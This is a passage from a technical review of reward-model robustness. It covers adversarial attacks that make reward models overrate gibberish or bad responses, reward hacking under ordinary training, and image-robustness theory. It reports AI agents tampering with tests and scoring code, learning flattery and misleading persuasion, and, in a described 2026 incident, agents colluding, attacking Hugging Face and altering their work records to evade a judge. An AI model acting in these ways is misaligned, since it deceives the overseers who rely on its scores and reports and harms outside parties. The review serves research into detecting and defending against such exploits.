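| Adv-RM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 79 |

For the last three columns, four people compared responses without knowing which attack had produced them. They judged only 50 samples per method, and the standard errors are mostly 5 or 6 points, so the differences between synonym swaps and the overoptimized policy could be chance. Adv-RM's advantage is much too large to be chance. But training its attacking policy took about 192 GPU-hours, as much as training an ordinary policy, while the synonym swaps needed no training.

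The results depend heavily on the judge. The success rate of synonym swaps against Skywork 27B was 20% with human judges, 56% with the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 2% with another language model, Llama 405B. For Adv-RM against Nemotron 70B, the rates were 83% with human judges, 71% with DeepSeek-R1 and 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may also fool the language-model judges, which would make the attack look weaker than it is.

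Adv-RM found a different weakness in each large reward model. Skywork 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. Attacks on Skywork transferred weakly to other models, and those on the two Nemotron models did not transfer between them. The errors therefore seem to be specific to each network, even though any reader would notice them.

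### Retraining on the attacks

An attack also produces training data if its successes can be labeled automatically. Bukharin and colleagues kept responses that scored above average on the target and on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an above-average response from the reference policy and labeled the attack as the worse response, without human review. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process.

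This labeling method is reliable only when the disagreement is large. Disagreement between the two models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among the attack's responses, but only −0.05 among the reference policy's. Penalizing every disagreement during ordinary training would therefore mostly add noise.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. When Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies on the repaired reward models, the policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. The peak quality in the synthetic experiments rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

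The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Each round adds 192 hours for the attack and 32 for a new reward model. That might be acceptable for a model with 8 billion parameters, but a developer would have to repeat the process for every new reward model, because attacks on one model provide little information about another.

Adv-RM also misses responses that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The reward steers the policy away from such responses. With λ at 10, a bad response that both models score at 2 earns −18. The two models in the synthetic experiments had the same training data and differed only in the random seed that set its order. If people in that data tended to prefer flattering answers, both models would probably overrate flattery, and Adv-RM would not find the error.

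Results from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit this explanation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, they used Adv-RM as one of several defenses in training Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how often the policy gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, and how often it cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the code.

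| Training | Gives in to the user | Cheats on code |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO with an Adv-RM reward model | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Their own method | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed a good part of both problems, but much of them remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remainder to biases that both reward models learned from their training data. Their method trains a second network to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations, and reduces the reward for responses that this network flags. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a competing defense, and their shared-bias explanation is an interpretation of the gap. But Adv-RM's blind spot for shared biases follows from how it works, so some gap of this kind is to be expected.

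### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's policy can write any text, but it starts from a model that writes fluent English and rarely moves far from readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) to search among texts that no fluent model would write.

A language model produces a sequence of numbers, each of which stands for a token. TOMPA uses a fixed table to replace each number with another before turning the sequence into text. If the attacking policy writes a normal sentence about a dog, the reward model receives an unrelated string of word fragments. Because a given token always has the same replacement, the policy can learn which of its own tokens lead to high scores, even though it never receives the scrambled text.

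Zhang and colleagues built the table in two ways. In one, they shuffled the reward model's vocabulary at random. In the other, they used a policy with a different vocabulary from the reward model's, so the same number stands for different tokens in the two models. They trained the policies on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with no KL penalty. The attack used only the scores that the reward model returned, so it needed neither a second reward model nor access to the weights.

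The main target was a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, built on Llama, that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues also attacked one built on Qwen. They tested each attack on 100 new prompts with eight responses per prompt, and counted a success when a response outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based: average score | Success | Qwen-based: average score | Success |
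|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning text repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. The Llama-based model scored it 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. Zhang and colleagues report no human evaluation of such texts, but nobody is likely to mistake the printed examples for answers.

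The reward model usually scores random tokens low, which is correct. This rules out the explanation that it gives unpredictable scores to anything unfamiliar. None of the 800 random sequences beat the GPT-5 answer on the Llama-based model, so the true rate is probably below about 0.4%. High-scoring texts are rare, but the search space is enormous. With a vocabulary of about 128,000, there are more than 10^10,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

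Scrambling the vocabulary did not by itself produce the high-scoring texts either. Before training, texts from the shuffled vocabulary scored −18.15 on average, even lower than random tokens, and only 9 of 800 beat the GPT-5 answer. The shuffle stayed the same throughout training, so the rise to 43.78 came entirely from reinforcement learning, which could use differences among bad scores to reach texts that random sampling would almost never produce.

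Some of these errors would also be hard to find by examining the texts piece by piece. In the setting with mismatched vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues cut the responses short and scored what was left. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below the GPT-5 answers, and the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30. The scores of the shortened responses did not predict this increase from the last eighth of the text.

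### Fixed tests and adaptive search

A 3-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 82.8% on RewardHackBench, but gibberish succeeded against a larger model in the series 800 times out of 800. These results can both be right because RewardHackBench measures how often a model shows flaws that someone thought of in advance, while TOMPA measures whether a search can find any flaw at all.

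Fixed tests score every model on the same pairs, so a developer can compare two models or check whether a repair worked. But a good result gives little information about flaws that the pairs don't contain, and developers can train on a published test until it no longer reveals much. HARVE shows how this could happen. It very effectively fixes the kinds of flaw in its examples, but nobody has yet run a new search for flaws in the edited models.

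Reusing the results of an adaptive attack as a fixed test wouldn't solve this, because Adv-RM's attacks mostly failed on models other than the one they were built for. Texts that fooled Nemotron 70B would make Nemotron 340B look robust, even though Adv-RM fooled the larger model 79% of the time when it searched for new attacks against it. An adaptive test therefore has to be rerun on each new model, which takes a lot of compute.

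A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the search may have been too weak. Tamber and colleagues compared an ordinary retriever, a model that ranks documents by relevance to a query, with one trained to resist random edits. The second looked much more robust against an attack with fewer candidates and at most 128 steps than against the full search of up to 512 steps. The same doubt applies to Adv-RM, where two rounds of retraining stopped the attack that had supplied the training data. Bukharin and colleagues did not try a different attack, such as a search that starts from scrambled text.

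### From an attack to ordinary training

The more closely ordinary training resembles these attacks, the more likely it is to reach the errors they found. Adv-RM and TOMPA both use standard reinforcement learning, as ordinary training does, but each differs from ordinary training in an important way.

Adv-RM starts its policy from an ordinary language model but changes the goal, so that most of the reward comes from getting low scores from a second reward model. An ordinary policy is not trained to make its responses bad. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, the overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. It met the strict criterion in 1.3% of cases, while Adv-RM met it every time against the same reward model.

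That comparison is limited because the ordinary policy trained for only 150 steps in the synthetic experiments, and a longer run might have done more damage. The strict criterion also counts only very bad responses, so it would miss a policy that made every answer slightly worse.

There is also evidence that the two kinds of search have something in common, since retraining on Adv-RM's attacks delayed the decline of ordinary policies. Both searches may exploit some of the same weaknesses, or the new pairs may have trained the reward model to score unfamiliar text lower in general. A simpler method called RRM, which adds comparisons with responses taken from other prompts, provides some support for the second explanation. Bukharin and colleagues found it a strong competitor, though training with Adv-RM was still more stable. Both explanations are probably partly true.

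Like ordinary training, TOMPA seeks a higher score from the target, but it changes the starting point and drops the KL penalty. Shuffling the vocabulary changes which texts the policy writes first. It does not really enlarge the feasible set, because an ordinary policy already gives some tiny probability to every sequence of tokens. TOMPA starts among scrambled texts, where small improvements in score can lead to large ones, while an ordinary policy starts among fluent answers, where the first steps toward gibberish would presumably lower its score. Nobody has mapped the scores between the two regions, though, and Nemotron 70B gives high scores to gibberish inside long texts, which suggests that some reward models may offer an easier route from fluent text to gibberish.

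The missing penalty may matter less than it seems. Suppose that the reference policy writes high-scoring gibberish with a probability of 10^−1000, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that its ordinary answers all score 17.48 while the gibberish scores 26.3 points more. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the tilted-policy formula multiplies the odds of gibberish by about 10^114, which still leaves it extremely rare. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 10^1142, and the best policy would write almost nothing else. But training would still have to find the gibberish, and no actual run would sample it unless a series of smaller improvements led the policy to it.

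Some of the flaws in RewardHackBench are much less spectacular but may be closer to what ordinary training finds. A policy that already writes fluent legal answers can drop a caveat by leaving out one sentence. If the reward model scores the shortened answer higher, as GRM-Llama-3.2 usually did, training will probably sample that change early and reinforce it.

Only training an ordinary policy can show which of a reward model's errors the policy reaches. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution. After its targeted attacks, it separately tests whether standard reinforcement learning exploits the same models "without adversarial intent".

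## What ordinary training finds when nobody is attacking

Ordinary training searches with less information than many attackers have. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the policy writes several responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes the responses that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. It doesn't use the reward model's gradients, so it has no direct information about how to get from an ordinary response to a very different text with a high score. The policy reaches such a text only if the responses it writes along the way score progressively higher.

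Ordinary training favors errors that come in degrees. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, some answers in every group will be longer than others, so training can reinforce length from the first step. Training also starts from a reference policy that writes fluent text, so the exploits it can easily reach are fluent too, such as an extra paragraph, a more confident tone or an answer that stops early.

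Training can reinforce only what the policy has sampled. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training mathematics models on 64 prompts per step with eight responses each, or 256,000 responses in 500 steps. An exploit with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear about every other step. The one-in-a-million exploit from the earlier example would probably never appear unless milder versions led up to it. Once an exploit appears, it can spread quickly. In one run, the first long, repetitive answers that passed the answer check appeared at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365.

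Training also stops at some point, so it can miss exploits that take longer to find. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares several scorers for mathematical solutions, in runs with no rule about answer format. The policy exploited two of them to reach a perfect reward within 50 to 100 steps. With a third, training went smoothly until step 400 and then suddenly collapsed. A developer who stopped at step 300 would have had little reason to distrust the third scorer.

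The KL penalty matters most for exploits that the reference policy rarely writes, and its effect depends on the coefficient. With the coefficient of 0.001 in *Stop Summation*, a policy with a KL of 20.7 nats, like the earlier one with the rare misspelling, would lose only 0.02 in reward. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.04, which would raise the loss to 0.83, about as much reward as its policies gained in total. But the penalty did not stop those policies from gaining much of that reward by writing longer answers.

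### Process reward models under increasing pressure

*Reward Under Attack* tests two kinds of process reward model on mathematics. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first mistake, so the reward is the lowest step score.

The first level of pressure involves no search. The researchers had GPT-4o edit existing solutions in eight ways and compared the scores before and after. Four of the edits, such as rewording a step or making it wordier, left the reasoning intact and changed the average score by at most 0.04. The other four removed or swapped the question, changed its numbers, or inserted an unfounded assumption into the solution. An unfounded assumption lowered the score by an average of 0.78 with the Qwen model but only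 0.15 with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. The results for swapped questions are harder to interpret, because the paper's text says that Skywork reliably penalizes them and Qwen largely does not, but its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

At the second level, the researchers attacked the models deliberately. They used gradients to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. With the smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the scores of flawed solutions to 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92. With the larger Skywork model the score barely changed, and with the Qwen model it fell. The researchers suggest that the Qwen model is protected by using the lowest step score as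 the score for the whole solution, because tokens that raise one step's score lower another's.

The third level is ordinary training. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with GRPO on the 2024 problems, and its only reward came from a process reward model.

| Reward model | Score under gradient attack | Reward during training | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 to 0.95 | about 0.1 to above 0.8 | peaked at 3–4% |
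| Qwen 7B | 0.66 to 0.44 | 1.0 within 100 steps | fell to 0% |

Of the two models, ordinary training more quickly exploited the one that had resisted the gradient attack. The policy learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so a model that detects mistakes has nothing to penalize. Scoring each answer by its lowest-scoring step probably made the exploit easier, since an answer with one harmless step has no other step that could lower the score.

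The policy trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the reward came from style, the researchers reworded the policy's solutions to 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The reference policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain over the reference policy, or 43%. This figure comes from the Skywork run alone.

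The researchers call the other 57% a content component, but it need not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. It may consist of exploits that survive rewording, such as a longer or more complicated argument. The size of the drop is also surprising, since rewording ordinary solutions had lowered Skywork's score by only 0.02. That earlier test used the 7-billion-parameter model and training used the smaller one, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they would fit a reward model that rewards style only in optimized solutions.

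The policy had little chance of earning its reward by solving problems correctly, because a model of this size solves almost no AIME problems and training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The larger models in *Stop Summation* had a better chance. One with 7 billion parameters, rewarded only by a process reward model, raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%. It exploited the reward model later, at step 270, when the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The best checkpoint came before that decline.

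### Answers with almost nothing in them

The training in *Stop Summation* reached training step 270 only after some fixes. When the algorithm summed the rewards of all later steps in an answer, steps of general thinking scored better than attempts at a solution. The policy learned to think without solving anything, and training collapsed at training step 25. Counting only the lowest-scoring step in each answer delayed the problem. In another version, the algorithm's baseline penalized answers with many steps, so the policy put everything into one very long step.

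The remaining exploit was to write only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, if anything. A polite remark is harmless in the middle of a solution but worthless as the whole answer. Checking the policy's answers against the correct ones on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable. The run that collapsed at step 365 also had this check, but its process rewards had twice the weight.

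*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a similar exploit, discovered by accident. The scorer was a general-purpose language model with 72 billion parameters that compared each response with a reference answer and output yes or no. In one run that collapsed, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, the KL divergence surged, and the policy produced only phrases that might introduce a solution. The scorer kept accepting them. The scorer in *Reward Under Attack* graded steps and had no reference answer, yet training produced almost the same response.

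A policy that writes fluent text can easily reach this exploit, because many solutions already begin with such a phrase and the policy only has to stop early. A person who read a few responses would notice it at once.

Templates can also raise the reward when no learned scorer is involved. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run on questions about charts in which the reward depended only on the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. A hand-written rule can check a format, so this result shows how a policy behaves under a poor reward but provides no evidence about errors in reward models.

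### Length, flattery and persuasion

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues studied how PPO changed answer length on three sets of preference data. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a set of general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of conversations. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and compared scores within each group. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD, and the rest came from longer answers.

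They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. These judges may favor length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight samples produced even longer answers on WebGPT and won only 48% of the time. Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average length from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT but had almost no effect on RLCD.

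In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, using answers that were correct and concise, correct and wordy, or incorrect. An older model favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A policy trained on such a model could raise its score by leaving out useful explanation.

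Process reward models may differ in how sensitive they are to length. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong length bias in some of them, but adding words barely changed the scores from the two models tested in *Reward Under Attack*.

All five models in the 2026 tests preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations, a method similar to HARVE, but this did not work well for flattery.

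Training experiments also provide direct evidence of flattery. Beigi and colleagues found that ordinary PPO doubled how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. In a separate test, they trained a policy to cheat on programming tasks, and it also became more flattering, although nothing in its reward encouraged that. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization toward others. It reports that flattery tends to go with shorter responses, so penalizing length might encourage flattery.

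The evidence about persuasion is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers. When the reward model was based on general preference data, training barely changed accuracy, but the share of answers approved by people who had three minutes to check each one rose by 9.4 percentage points. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, people's approval of its answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The policies had learned to invent evidence and quote selectively.

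Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, but with a hand-written reward. A program earned it by passing the two simplest unit tests for the problem, so the reward's errors are not those of a learned objective.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story. The policy was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. Since the policy usually lacked the information to identify the right answer and the reward model had no story to check it against, training could reward little except sounding right. According to the critique, Wen's team regards the reward model's limited information as part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full story either.

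Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing story does not explain everything. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary training acts on it.

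### Familiar features or new outputs

Wang and colleagues classify wordiness as feature-level exploitation, in which the policy exaggerates a property that the reward model associates with quality. Training might also find outputs unlike any that the reference policy produced or the preference data contained. The distinction matters because a developer can test for a familiar feature in advance.

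One way to test whether a suspected feature explains a gain in reward is to hold that feature constant. When Singhal and colleagues held length constant on WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained, which is strong evidence that a familiar feature, length, was responsible. On Stack Exchange, about half remained, and the method can't show whether that half was real improvement or some other exploit. The rewording test in *Reward Under Attack* has the same limitation. It also changes many aspects of style at once, so it doesn't identify the feature responsible.

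The course of training can also help show whether an exploit exaggerates a familiar feature or is a new kind of output. A familiar feature should already vary among the reference policy's responses, and the score should rise steadily as the feature becomes more pronounced. If the exploit is a new kind of output, the score may jump when it first appears, without milder versions beforehand. The relationship between feature and score also needs checking over the range that the policy reaches. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that reward rises little with length beyond about 100 tokens. If that is true of a given reward model, length alone would not explain why a policy's answers kept growing to 500 tokens.

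Evidence from inside the reward model is harder to interpret. *Reward Bias Substitution* also describes research in which exploits based on wordiness and on flattery produced nearly the same internal activations, and a detector for either one also caught the other. The two exploits may depend on a shared feature, or the detectors may respond to anything that looks over-optimized. The failure to remove flattery with a single direction doesn't show that flattery is new, since people have always flattered one another and preference data contain plenty of examples.

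By these standards, length, flattery and false confidence are familiar features that training pushes too far. The empty answers are harder to classify. Their wording is ordinary, but the reference policy would rarely end an answer there. For a process reward model, even the input is ordinary, because it has scored many solutions that begin with the same sentence. It correctly judges that the sentence contains no mistake. The error is using that judgment as the reward for a complete answer, so making the reward model more stable around its training examples would not remove the problem.

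Developers could settle many such cases by computing the exploit's probability under the reference policy, which takes one pass through the model. They could then search the preference data for similar responses. An exploit that is improbable under the policy and rare in the data, and whose score does not follow from features measured on ordinary text, would be a good candidate for something new. The gibberish from the scrambled-vocabulary attack would probably qualify, but none of the exploits from ordinary training described here resembles it.

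### Agents that can act on the scorer

All of these exploits are texts that a fixed scorer overrates. If a policy only writes text, its output can't change the reward function r(x, y). An agent with tools can also run programs and change files, and some of those actions may change r itself. Even a reward model that rated every possible text correctly would fail if the agent could replace the model's score with a higher one. A set of input texts can't describe a search that includes such actions, so the threat model has to list the actions the agent can take and the parts of the system it can reach.

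Agents also exploit scorers without tampering with them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose reward came partly from a judge that scored its individual steps. After update 30, the judge's reward kept rising while the reward for the finished result fell. The agent had exaggerated a behavior that the judge rewarded, much as a chatbot does with length. It kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never delivered a result. It used up its allowance in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. Phasing out the step reward during training largely fixed the problem.

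METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several companies' models tampered with the tests or scoring code in its evaluations. The scorers were hand-written programs, and the models received no reward during the evaluations. METR infers that the models had learned to cheat during training, where similar behavior had probably been rewarded.

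OpenAI's o3 cheated in this way in 0.7% of runs on one group of tasks. On a second group the rate was more than 43 times as high, and on one task o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that agents cheated more on the second group because they could read the entire scoring function, though those tasks were also harder and the agents had different supporting software. METR knew of only one case in which a person cheated this way on the same tasks, even though people were offered money for high scores.

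Some of these models could also recognize what they were doing. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time. An agent that understands how the scoring works can aim for a weakness it has never sampled, so the limit on what ordinary training finds by chance no longer protects the scorer.

A larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many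 of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had received tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to solve honestly.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own work, because they believed that a language model would read them and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI does not appear to have implemented such a learned judge. The actual scorer checked for a piece of data that only a successful attack was supposed to reveal. Because the incident took place during an evaluation, it does not show what training against a reward model would produce.

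Reinforcement learning may make models more likely to exploit their evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model that had much more reinforcement learning, on the same tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the evaluation in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of research on evaluation failures. The benchmark paper calls this strong evidence of an association, but the review calls it suggestive because the comparison covers one family of models under one protocol.

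*EvalSafetyGap* also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate. A policy that exploits errors in a reward model, a program that passes only the visible tests and an agent that rewrites the scoring code all get more reward than their behavior warrants. But better preference data would help only with the first, and restricting access to the scoring code would help only with the last.

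## Whether robustness to one adversary protects against another

A developer can train a reward model only on attacks that someone can generate, but a policy may find others. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal use "source threat model" for the inputs a defender trains against and "target threat model" for the inputs an attacker later uses. If the source contains the target, protection carries over, because the worst input in a set is at least as bad as the worst input in any part of it. When a developer trains on a small norm ball and then lets a policy write anything, the target contains the source instead. Most of the evidence on how much protection survives comes from images.

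### Image attacks that the defender has not trained on

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests image classifiers only on attacks they were not trained on. It has grown to 19 attacks, none of which uses an Lp limit on pixel changes. One adds snowflakes to a photograph, another overlays wood-like rings, and a third covers parts of it with colored polygons. In each case the attacker controls a list of numbers δ, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and a fixed procedure uses δ to alter the original photograph. The attacker uses PGD to look for the worst δ within a norm ball, which limits the settings of the visual effect instead of the pixel changes.

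The main score is a classifier's average accuracy over eight of the attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested with human participants whether the pictures kept their meaning at the distortion level used. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ℓ∞ attack has a radius of 4 on the 255-point pixel scale.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
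| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2, large-scale pretraining | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Training on a norm ball gave ResNet-50, a standard image network, some but very uneven protection against attacks outside the ball, and lowered its ordinary accuracy by at least 20 points. ℓ2 training raised accuracy from 0% to 39.7% against an attack that alters an image's JPEG compression data, but only from 0% to 0.3% against the polygon attack. The whole advantage of ℓ2 over ℓ∞ training comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the ℓ2 network averages 10.2% accuracy and the ℓ∞ network 10.4%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but that advice seems to depend on whether the unforeseen attack resembles the JPEG one.

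ConvNeXt-V2-large, a more recent network with no adversarial training, misclassified every image under the ℓ∞ attack but still did better on the unforeseen attacks than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. The two kinds of robustness were correlated across all the models in the study, so robustness inside the ball is some evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two particular models. Every model in the table fails on more than 70% of the images under unforeseen attacks.

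Combining two methods improved accuracy against the unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10. A data augmentation method called PixMix gave 15.0%, ℓ∞ training gave 37.3%, and the two together gave 45.1%.

### A ball measured by perception

Another approach is to train against an adversary whose allowed changes include more of the likely attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with perceptual adversarial training, which keeps the procedure of Mądry and colleagues but replaces the ℓp ball with a limit on LPIPS, an existing network-based measure of how different two images look. They tested the classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, warping and recoloring. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all five.

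| Training | No attack | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ ball | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 ball | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Warping only | 77.1% | 0.6% |
| Perceptual ball | 72.6% | 32.5% |

The protection can be narrow. The classifier trained on warping withstood warping on 65.3% of images, but it withstood all five attacks on only 0.6%.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the advantage of the perceptual ball by measuring the attacks with different distance metrics. Attacks that people find about equally noticeable can be at very different Lp distances from the original image, so an Lp ball large enough to contain them all would ruin the classifier's accuracy. LPIPS puts them at similar distances, so a moderate radius covers most of them.

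Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual set therefore contains a large part of the sets used to test it. The 32.5% is much stronger evidence for choosing a larger source than for protection beyond the source. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack cut the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, even within a limit on perceptual distance. Perceptual training also gained less on ImageNet-UA. On a 100-class subset, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 26.2% for perceptual training and 22.6% for the best Lp training.

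### The condition for extending robustness to a larger set

Dai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse a model can do when the target T contains the source S. They split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a top-level classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. For a given original x, take the worst input in S and the worst input in T. Both belong to T, so their features can't be further apart than the two most distant inputs in T. The average of this largest distance over the data is the variation:

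V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Suppose that moving the features by 1 changes the classifier's output by at most σ, and that changing the output by 1 changes the loss by at most ρ. Writing L_S and L_T for the average worst-case losses under the two threat models,

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

A defender who doesn't know T can't measure V(h, T). The theorem becomes useful for training only if the variation over the source limits the variation over the target. Dai and colleagues state this condition with an expansion function s, which must satisfy

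V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor that the model class allows. The function must also increase with its input, never fall below it, and shrink to zero as the input does. If such a function exists, making the model steadier on the source lowers the limit on the loss from moving to the target.

The linear reward model with 1,000 features, each with a weight of magnitude 0.01, meets the condition. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, two inputs can differ in score by at most 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2. Within a radius of 5, they can differ by 100. The ratio is 50 for every linear reward, so s(v) = 50v works, and reducing the maximum difference tenfold in the small ball also reduces it tenfold in the large one. Dai and colleagues prove a more general version for linear features and Lp balls, provided the features do not respond vastly more strongly in one direction than in another.

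A nonlinear model can violate the condition. For example, a reward model could give the same score to everything within 0.1 of each training response but add 50 points to some responses further away. Its variation would be 0 on the source and 50 on the target. Since an expansion function s must satisfy s(0) = 0, none fits. Ordinary training is the extreme case, because its source contains only the original input, so the variation there is always zero.

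Whether the condition holds for neural networks is an open question, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. For each of two sources, they measured 315 saved versions of adversarially trained image classifiers. When the source was an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8 and the target had radius 16, the variation grew by a factor of at most 1.72. When the source was an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the target also included an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8, the factor reached 16. A linear bound held for these networks, but the targets were only moderately larger than the sources, and other networks could behave differently.

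The theory also suggests penalizing variation on the source directly during training. On CIFAR-10, this penalty raised accuracy against a combination of larger balls, warping and recoloring from 2.48% to 12.59% with an ℓ∞ source, and from 0.33% to 11.77% with an ℓ2 source. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by about 10 and 3 points, respectively. Adding the penalty to perceptual training raised accuracy against the attack by Laidlaw and colleagues from 9.8% to 30.8%, without reducing accuracy on unmodified images.

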